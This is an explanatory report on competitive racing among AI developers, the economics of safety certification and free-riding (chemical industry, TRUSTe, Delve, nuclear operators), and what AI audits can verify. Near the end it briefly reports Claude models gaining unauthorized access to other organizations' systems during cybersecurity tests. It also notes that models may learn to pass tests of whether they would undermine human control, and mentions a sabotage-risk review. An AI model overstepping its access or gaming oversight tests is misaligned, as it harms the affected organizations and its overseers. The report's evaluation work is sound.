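Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* below 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters happen, stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. A firm's own capability raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller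 rate *β*.

In the racing pattern, both firms always advance at full speed. In the pacing pattern, two firms that are both at the threshold advance together, no faster than the threshold rises. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait for it. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by departing from it alone. Fudenberg and Koh show that the outcome depends on an "effective hazard", a single number that summarizes the danger of racing. The cutoffs for this number are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these are 0.5 and 1.

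| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is lasting pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

In the model, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain because each firm has its own future profits to lose. When the danger is low, restraint won't last, however open the firms are. But the firms in the model know how great the danger is, and real developers may not. An evaluation that convinced both companies that their next AI systems were dangerous could slow a race even if it revealed nothing about either company's conduct. Reassuring test results could speed the race up.

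Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. At an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 under the formulas and racing about 0.345 for firms that start level at the threshold, so both prefer pacing. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down alone while its rival keeps racing, and gets 0.340 instead of the 0.345 it would have got by racing. That small loss is enough to make a firm that distrusts its rival keep racing. Credible evidence that the rival is also holding back is most useful in this range.

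Hidden progress delays that evidence. In an extension of the model, a firm's internal capability becomes public only when the firm deploys it, after a lag *L*. A firm that abandons pacing can race unseen for that long and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If it keeps racing, its rival can't catch up, because both firms have the same top speed.

Pacing can survive a longer concealment lag when the hazard is higher. With the profit rates above, a discount rate of 3 (as in several of the paper's examples) and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, the formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.61, measured in the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If the hazard is 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. Once the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by admitting an embedded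 evaluator such as METR, a research organization that tests frontier models, to track their internal research. An auditor who examines only released models would not shorten the lag.

Even then, racing remains an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model. Openness makes pacing possible, but two firms will still race if each expects the other to.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops developing cannot start again, and each firm learns of the other's stop after a random delay. If firms learn too slowly, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and it ends in certain disaster. The paper also considers firms that suspect their rival will never stop. When that suspicion is very strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

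At intermediate levels of trust, detecting somewhat sooner that a rival has stopped can make matters worse. A firm can stop at once and hope that its rival does too, or carry on until it confirms that the rival has stopped. Faster confirmation makes waiting less risky, so each firm is tempted to let the other go first, which can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately. The equilibrium returns when detection becomes faster still. An audit regime that cuts the detection delay from a year to six months would therefore not necessarily get half the benefit of one that nearly eliminates it.

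### Audited safety and unlimited speed

An auditor could truthfully report that Larkfield spends a quarter of its computing power on safety while Larkfield trains new models faster than ever. Auditing safety effort and limiting speed are different policies, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much their results might differ.

The model covers a "takeoff period", from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. They spend another 5% on safety research and use the rest to serve customers. If a catastrophe occurs at any developer, all three lose everything they have at stake. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds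 of winning.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets one research share for all three developers, at the level that maximizes their joint payoff. They would accept such a long delay together because none of them falls behind the others. A developer deciding alone risks losing the prize, and it counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. In the model, it will accept one more month of delay only if that lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk, by at least 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points under the common rule.

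Gan then raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, as a strict and fully effective audit regime might. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. But the developers also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, because better safety makes speed less dangerous, and this leaves no computing power to serve customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

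Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. In the model, the accord can reduce risk but does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from getting ahead. Restraint by one developer alone would also have little effect. If it cut its research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, its two rivals would slow only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as when the rule binds everyone.

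The precise figures deserve little weight, because the model calculates the 69 months from a set of assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the research share at 50% and then adjusted the importance of arriving first until racing developers would choose that share. The 5% safety share, the doubling of computing power every six months, the size of the prize and the discount rate are also assumptions.

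If the starting chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, so the direction of the result is the same but the gap is much smaller. If the starting chance is below about 12%, no degree of competition in the model reproduces the assumed race.

Gan's model also assumes that developers earn nothing from serving customers, so they can divert all the computing power used for that to research without losing revenue. A real company would lose revenue, and would probably offset less of a safety requirement by speeding up. The model further assumes that the prize depends only on who arrives when, so no buyer, insurer or government rewards a developer for passing its audit. If governments bought only from audited companies, safety would affect who won the prize, and developers might gain less from racing. Gan's result therefore applies to audits that improve safety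 work but have no commercial consequences.

A different kind of openness does slow the race in this model. If every developer immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' result, because teams in their model learn how strong their rivals are without gaining their capabilities. Gan treats complete publication as an ideal case. Real releases come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

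A limit on speed would still need auditors to check how much computing power went into training and research, because a developer that secretly exceeded its research share would improve its odds of winning. As in the repeated game, how quickly the auditors caught a breach would matter.

### Releasing early and waiting for others

The models discussed so far are mostly about how fast companies develop their systems. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) is about when companies release them. Two firms each have a product that may be unsafe, and each can release it now or test it first and release it later. A firm that releases an unsafe product withdraws it and pays for part of the resulting damage. A firm that releases a safe product before its rival keeps more than half of the later market.

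Suppose a product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and testing takes one period and never misses a fault. A monopoly earns 1 per period from a safe product and loses 5 on an unsafe one, so releasing now would lose an average of 0.2 in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2). The firms would jointly do best to wait for the test results.

The firms may not wait. Suppose there is a 72% chance that both products are safe, and the firms value both periods equally. If the first to release keeps 80% of the later market, its advantage over an even split is worth 0.72 × 0.3, or about 0.22. That exceeds the loss of 0.2 from releasing early, so each firm releases early whatever the other does.

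If the early firm keeps only 70%, the advantage is worth about 0.14. That isn't enough for a firm to release early alone, but two firms that release together share both the market and the loss, so each loses 0.1. Each will release early if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute this second kind of race to a "fear of missing out". If the early firm keeps only 60%, both firms wait.

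Perfect tests did not prevent the premature releases in this example, because nothing required the firms to wait for the tests. A certificate would change their behaviour if the law required it before release, or if customers refused to buy without it. A certificate issued six months after release would come too late to prevent a premature one.

Competition can also make firms release products too slowly to maximize their joint profits. When tests are unreliable and the two products are likely to share the same faults, a firm can learn about its own product by waiting to see whether its rival's causes harm. If both firms reason this way, neither releases, or only one does. Prompt public reports of accidents would make waiting more attractive, because a firm would learn more from its rival's release.

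This kind of delay can benefit the public. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would do great harm, society usually does best if neither firm releases early. But if one firm releases first while the other watches, the first firm's customers and the people around them bear the risk. Similarity between products also has a drawback when tests are good. It makes both products more likely to be safe and to compete later, which increases the reward for releasing first.

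### People in a simulated race

All these results depend on companies calculating correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people recruited online raced for money. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

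Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even with the 90% maximum, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. Over nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would each finish with 59 points. A player who chose Unsafe only once against a rival who always chose Safe would win outright but face a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected 99 points.

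The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time on average. The rate was 64% in the group with the lowest maximum risk and 56% in each of the other two. The researchers had preregistered predictions that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither.

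The finding in the title came from later, exploratory analysis. Participants who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the statistical support is weak. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, participants who were further behind chose Unsafe more often. This association was narrowly significant in one of the two fullest statistical models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After a round in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, the estimated association was in the opposite direction.

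The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In a simpler version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This fits the repeated game, in which how careful each company is depends on what it has seen the other do. It doesn't prove that the rival's move caused the choice, since both players' earlier choices shaped the course of each race. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that only the players bore the risk, whereas a real accident could harm people outside the race.

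After each round, every participant saw the rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk. Safety was therefore fully visible, yet more than half of the choices were unsafe. The experiment had no group that played without this information, so visibility may still have helped. A direct test would hide the rival's choices from some pairs, or reveal them several rounds late, and compare how often each group chose Safe.

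## How developers who take shortcuts benefit from a shared label

Companies can profit from a safety label without doing the safety work behind it. Customers who have learned to trust certified developers will trust every company that holds the certificate, and sometimes companies without one. A company free-rides when it benefits from the trust created by other companies' safety work without bearing the cost of that work. It can do this by staying outside a certification scheme, joining it and ignoring the rules, certifying only the part of its business that would pass, or finding a certifier that asks few questions.

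### Sharing an industry's reputation from outside

Larkfield's uncertified rival can profit from Larkfield's certificate. If years of careful work by certified developers persuade the public that AI is safe, nervous customers will start buying and lawmakers will feel less pressure to regulate. The rival benefits from both, while Larkfield pays for the audits. An accident at the rival could also hurt Larkfield, because a frightened public may turn against every AI company.

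A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of American chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident harmed other companies more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the industry set up a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care.

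Companies outside such a programme can also benefit from it. Nash, writing about trade associations' environmental codes, points out that a firm can profit from an association's lobbying without joining. In 1990, only 130 of the roughly 1,500 chemical firms that King and Lenox studied took part in Responsible Care, although these were mostly large firms and together had about a third of the plants.

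Non-members may have been only partial free riders. They cut their emissions faster after the programme began, while members kept improving at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that had not joined. A public list of participants would have this effect in AI if buyers and insurers consulted it, but it would put little pressure on non-signatories and foreign developers whose customers did not.

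### Joining without doing the work

The Chemical Manufacturers Association made Responsible Care a condition of membership in 1989. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours, but set no targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

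Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, distinguishes free-riding by outsiders from two other problems. In adverse selection, poor performers join because they have the most to hide. In moral hazard, members make less effort once they have joined. A member that does little still gets a better image, and after an accident it can argue that it followed accepted practice. Careful members lose out because outsiders can no longer tell them from the rest.

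King and Lenox tested for both problems with data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, including the toxic releases that American manufacturers must report to the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. So were companies with well-known names, which had a more legitimate reason to care about the industry's image.

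Members did not clean up faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in two of the statistical models, but the difference was not significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies or plants. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to conclude that the programme did harm, but are more confident that it did no good. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

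Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and reached a harsher conclusion. To separate the effect of joining from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, they used factors that predicted participation, such as whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. They estimate that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme, while pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4% a year. The estimate relies on the assumption that these factors affected pollution only through participation.

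The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that participation prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched participants with similar non-participants, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. Members may have worked harder to prevent accidents because an explosion wrecks a company's own plant, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. A voluntary AI code might likewise do more for a model's reliability than for safeguards that protect strangers.

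Responsible Care required outside certification from 2005, but two studies covering 1996 to 2010 detected no resulting improvement. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Neither result rules out a modest benefit. But if the codes still set no targets, an auditor could confirm that a plant had a pollution programme even though its pollution was not falling.

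The trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, gives its own figures in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024). Nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits. Since 2017, members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen by 45%, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%, with 14% more facilities reporting them. Without figures for non-members, these numbers cannot show what the programme contributed.

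Certified facilities have also differed in how well they follow ISO 14001, an international standard for how companies manage their effect on the environment. As a group, they did not perform significantly better than uncertified ones. Only those that implemented the standard thoroughly did. Thorough and poor implementers held the same certificate, so customers could not use it to tell them apart. The standard may still do some good on average, since adopting it was associated with lower carbon emissions relative to business size among 583 listed companies in 46 countries.

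Outsiders can expose this kind of free-riding by measuring results instead of checking paperwork. King and Lenox could do so only because the law required plants to report their releases, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. In AI, the nearest equivalents would be mandatory incident reports and unannounced tests by auditors.

### Certifying only the convenient part

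In the earlier example, Larkfield's careless rival did not apply for a certificate worth $20 million because passing the audit would have cost $40 million. Suppose the scheme lets it submit only its consumer chatbot, which it can bring up to standard for $5 million. If buyers assume the seal covers the whole company, the rival gains $15 million without improving its other systems, and the people who rely on those systems bear the risk.

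TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, had a gap of this kind. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* describes how RealNetworks, Microsoft and Apple kept their seals despite widely criticized privacy failures. TRUSTe officials explained that the company did not handle cases involving software applications. A commenter cited in the article said TRUSTe's website did not mention this exception.

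A certificate can also be limited to a short period. Many technology companies show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how a company protects data. In IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the security adviser Jeff Brown points out that even the fuller Type II version covers only specified controls during a limited period. Buyers may treat the report as a guarantee of security, which it was not designed to be.

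Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI auditors to examine the whole company, because a test of one product would not reveal weak security or poor decisions by managers elsewhere in the business. They also propose that audit findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model.

A smaller developer may have good reasons to certify a single product first, since a full audit costs more. The scheme can allow this without misleading buyers if each certificate lists the systems it does not cover. Anyone could then compare the certificate with what the company sells, but only an auditor with inside access could check for systems the company uses internally.

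### Buying an easy certificate

A company can avoid a demanding audit if a lenient certifier offers the same seal, or one that buyers think is as good. The certifier benefits too. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman observes that tough rules are unlikely when a certifier earns a fee for every certificate it issues and nothing for rejecting an applicant.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman) reports that websites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Edelman compared the list of certified sites with safety findings from SiteAdvisor, a service that rated websites. Large commercial sites have more opportunities to misbehave and might also be more interested in seals, but a significant difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat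 stricter requirements and a better record.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides' figures could be correct. Suppose 5% of all websites are untrustworthy, but 20% of applicants are, because dubious sites have more to gain from a seal. If the certifier rejects 12 of every 100 applicants, all of them untrustworthy, then 8 of the 88 certified sites, or about 9%, are untrustworthy. Even though every rejection was correct, a certified site is nearly twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site chosen at random. A rejection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who applied.

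In 2026 an anonymous writer made much more serious allegations about Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other security audits. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) describes working for one of the start-up's customers. According to DeepDelver, the customer could publish a web page listing its security measures before it had done any of the work, and forms came with evidence already filled in, including minutes of board meetings that had never happened. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve drafted the auditors' conclusions, and that more than 99% of its clients had recently used one of two audit firms.

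The most concrete evidence comes from client reports that leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. IANS describes an analysis that found nearly identical text in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusion was identical in all 259 Type II reports, including a sentence with a missing word.

Delve denies the allegations. It says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, that customers can choose their own auditor, and that the supposedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. Templates could explain much of the repeated wording, since auditors generally use stock phrases. They would not explain conclusions written before the review period ended, which is another allegation. The matching text is therefore strong evidence that the reports had a common source, but weaker evidence that nobody tested the controls.

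The commercial consequences came quickly. Villpress' *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* (2026) reported in April that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, had cut ties with it. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to competitors. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action, and DevelopmentCorporate reports that Accorp, one of the two audit firms, denied any affiliation with Delve. These events show a loss of confidence in the company but do not establish whether its reports were false.

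If the allegations are true, the losers include businesses that entrusted data to Delve's customers, and competitors that paid for real audits. The customers' position is less clear. Some may have believed they were compliant, but DeepDelver admits that the writer's company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them. A buyer who saw only one report could not have noticed the repetition, but a body that collected every report could have found it with a simple text comparison. That body could also have noticed companies shopping for lenient auditors.

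### What it takes to make cheating unprofitable

Suppose a company that fakes compliance saves an amount *S*. With probability *p* someone catches it, and it then loses *F*, which includes fines, damages and the value of the certificate it forfeits. Its average gain from cheating is *S* − *pF*, so cheating does not pay if

*p* × *F* > *S*.

If a shortcut saves $20 million and has a 10% chance of being detected, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to deter it. The table shows how that figure changes with the chance of detection. The last column assumes that losing the certificate costs the company $60 million, or $20 million a year for three years.

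| Chance of detection | Total penalty must exceed | Fines and damages must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400 million | $340 million |
| 10% | $200 million | $140 million |
| 25% | $80 million | $20 million |
| 50% | $40 million | Nothing, as losing the certificate is enough |

A heavier penalty can make up for weak detection only if the company can pay it. A start-up worth $50 million can lose no more than that, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 40% to deter it. Mistakes by auditors also raise the required penalty. If honest companies have a 2% chance of getting the same penalty by mistake, cheating adds only eight percentage points to the risk, and the penalty has to exceed $250 million.

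Auditors have more chances to catch a shortcut when the evidence lasts. If the company skips the work once and the evidence survives for five years, five independent annual audits that each have a 10% chance of finding it will together have a 41% chance. The penalty needed to deter the company then drops to about $49 million. Developers therefore have a reason to delete old test logs, which is why a certification scheme has reason to require them to keep those logs. If the company instead saves $20 million every year, it will on average collect $200 million before anyone catches it, so a fine equal to one year's saving would do little to deter it.

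The condition offers one explanation of Responsible Care's results. In its early years, companies graded themselves and the association expelled nobody, so both *p* and *F* were low. Outside auditors may have raised *p*, but even a 50% chance of detection does little to deter a company that would save $20 million and face a penalty of only $5 million. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill noted that the association can expel members, but cited an analysis that credited the programme's success more to pressure from other executives than to that power. The emissions data suggest that this pressure was too weak, at least on pollution.

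### How nuclear operators police one another

Peer pressure seems to have worked much better in American nuclear power. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, months after a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They feared that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote one chief executive telling the others, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee".

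INPO's inspectors examine a plant's equipment, procedures, staff and management, then brief the chief executive in front of the company's managers. By 2010 they had done more than 1,200 reviews. Each year INPO also gathers the chief executives and shows them every utility's grade by name, from one (best) to five (worst). An executive who had been through this called it "management by embarrassment".

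Embarrassment was not enough to fix the problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. INPO found that managers were not enforcing standards, and a year later it found serious problems again. A stern letter and a private meeting with the chief executive did not resolve them. INPO then formed an industry panel, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes, and safety improved.

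INPO cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessments, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. A manager who knows this may give in to colleagues before anyone calls the regulator. Executives quoted in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) instead credit the involvement of chief executives, and the article plays down federal authority and penalties.

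Insurance adds to the pressure. Slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, and from James Ellis, a former head of INPO, list insurance costs among the ways INPO holds companies to account. Devanney, a nuclear power blogger, believes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Each owner also has a direct financial stake in the others' safety. The U.S. *Senate Hearing 107-666* explains that most of the roughly $9 billion then available to compensate victims would come from premiums that reactor owners would pay only after an accident, even one at someone else's plant.

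Reactors have become more reliable since INPO began. Taylor and Wolak report that output rose from less than half of capacity in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010, and that the risk of unplanned outages fell most at the plants where it had been highest. Because every utility with a reactor belongs to INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members. Over the same period, the NRC also changed its oversight, fewer companies came to own the plants, and new pricing rules rewarded reliability. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* accuses the NRC of giving in to the industry, so a good record could also have led the regulator to relax too much.

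INPO keeps its reports confidential. It originally sent them to the whole industry, but their wording was so tactful that they lost much of their force. It now sends each report only to the plant's owner, and Ellis told the oil spill commission that this had made discussions more candid. But confidentiality also means that the public cannot use INPO's work to tell a good plant from a bad one, and has to rely on insurers and the NRC to act on what they learn.

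The arrangement may also depend on members remembering why they joined. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors belongs to INPO's scheme for suppliers. Another hopes to join, and others have not ruled it out. An adviser to one start-up thought it too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee small reactors. An accident at a non-member company would still damage INPO's member utilities.

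### Which of these conditions AI has

| Condition | US nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Yes, about 25 operators by 2012 | Yes, even fewer |
| One company's accident threatens all | Yes, because other fuels can replace nuclear power | Perhaps, but customers may be unwilling to give up AI |
| Little profit from taking risks | Yes, where regulators set prices | No |
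| Companies share the cost of an accident | Yes, through the deferred premiums | No comparable fund |
| A regulator that can stop operations | Yes, and every plant needs its licence | Uncertain, and the White House accord is voluntary |
| Agreed measures of safe operation | Yes, such as unplanned shutdowns | Only in part |

The difference in profits may be the hardest to overcome. A utility with regulated prices earned little extra by running an unsafe reactor, and it did not compete with other utilities for customers. Taylor and Wolak worry that this protection is weakening as more plants sell power on open markets. In Texas in 2011, the price of a megawatt-hour reached $3,000, while a nuclear plant's running costs were about $15, so an owner had a strong reason to put off a safety shutdown. A frontier developer is similarly tempted whenever it is close to releasing a leading model.

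Taylor and Wolak compare nuclear power with banking, where companies did less to restrain one another before the 2008 financial crisis. They suggest that banks had less to fear from a public backlash because people considered finance essential to the economy. If businesses come to depend on AI as they depend on banks, developers will have less reason to fear that a competitor's accident will close them all down.

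Governments could create some of the missing conditions by requiring developers to contribute to a common fund after a catastrophe, which would give each developer a reason to watch the others. They could also decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues ask them to do so quickly. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King observes that effective schemes discipline members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

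AI developers could not copy INPO's inspections without changes. Competition law often limits the penalties that companies can agree to impose on one another. INPO's teams also include engineers on loan from other utilities, who learn little that would help their employers take customers from the plant they inspect. Engineers from a competing AI developer would learn how close Larkfield was to its next model. In Armstrong and colleagues' analysis of an AI race, knowing a competitor's progress can lead a company to cut its own precautions, so Larkfield would need inspectors who do not work for its competitors.

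## What an AI safety audit checks and how much it can establish

Larkfield has now found auditors who do not work for its competitors. They will read its records, test its newest model, interview its staff and write a report. How much outsiders can learn from the report depends on the question the auditors set out to answer and how much Larkfield lets them see.

### From a claim to a published report

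The auditors first need a claim they can check, which has to be more specific than "Our models are safe." Larkfield could claim, for example, that it tested the same version of the model that it released, with the filters switched on, and that the model gave usable help with a biological weapon in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. To check this, the auditors would compare the tested and released versions, read the test logs and repeat some of the attempts.

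If Larkfield chose all the claims that auditors check, it could leave out its weak points. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want auditors to compare a company's conduct with its own safety policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits they propose would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

Companies rarely make precise claims about the largest risks. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that their statements about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and a good score may mean only that the model learned during training to do well on that test. Cotra, who worked on an investigation by the evaluation organization METR, thinks outsiders should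 for now concentrate on producing new evidence, as scientists do, rather than on verifying companies' claims.

Once they have agreed on the claims, the auditors need access. An ordinary customer can only send requests to Larkfield's model and read its answers. Depending on how much confidence outsiders need, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors examine the model's internal workings, its training, the company's use of computing power and the records of its safety decisions. Larkfield could show its most sensitive files to only a few of the auditors, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also have an AI system summarize the files, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

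Auditors can combine what a company gives them with what they already know. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers used confidential material from Anthropic as well as public documents, outside research and METR's own measurements of the model.

Sometimes a company discovers a problem while preparing its records for outsiders. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling material for METR, the company came across some transcripts that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

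Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures when testing, since a company can prepare for tests it picked itself. The logs may show that Larkfield released a model after a bad result, but the auditors will probably have to interview the decision-makers to learn why.

The auditors then show Larkfield a draft so that it can correct factual errors. The risk is that the company will also talk them out of an unwelcome conclusion, or repair its own documents so thoroughly that nobody learns what was wrong with them. METR has dealt with the second problem by publishing two reviews. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR reviewed both the original and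 the expected revision, advising readers to rely on its review of the original. METR (2026) had done much the same in March with two versions of the sabotage report.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public could get a summary or a redacted version. Redactions can remove much of the evidence, as they did in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since revealing a leader's progress can intensify a race. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and without seeing it,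 readers cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

Cotra argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible, partly because outsiders could then tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Publication would also let companies copy one another's safety methods and let independent scientists join the debate. When publication isn't possible, an evaluator can at least tell readers what kind of evidence is missing. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

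Finally, the findings need an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They propose combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, with extra reviews after a release or serious incident and automated monitoring of what changes daily. A report should also state the period it covers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covers exactly four weeks.

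### Three different ways to pass

An auditor who passes Larkfield may be vouching for its management, its compliance with its own rules, or the safety of its models. People who see only the certification seal could easily mistake one of these claims for another.

| What the auditor examines | What a pass means |
|---|---|
| Management system, under ISO/IEC 42001 | Larkfield has an organized process for managing AI risks |
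| Compliance with Larkfield's safety framework | Larkfield did what it said it would do |
| Remaining risk | The danger left after all safeguards is low enough to accept |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. It requires the organization to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Both a frontier developer and a small firm that uses a chatbot to answer customers can be certified. The standard does not set a maximum level of danger for a model, so a certifier can approve a well-run process without judging whether its results are good enough.

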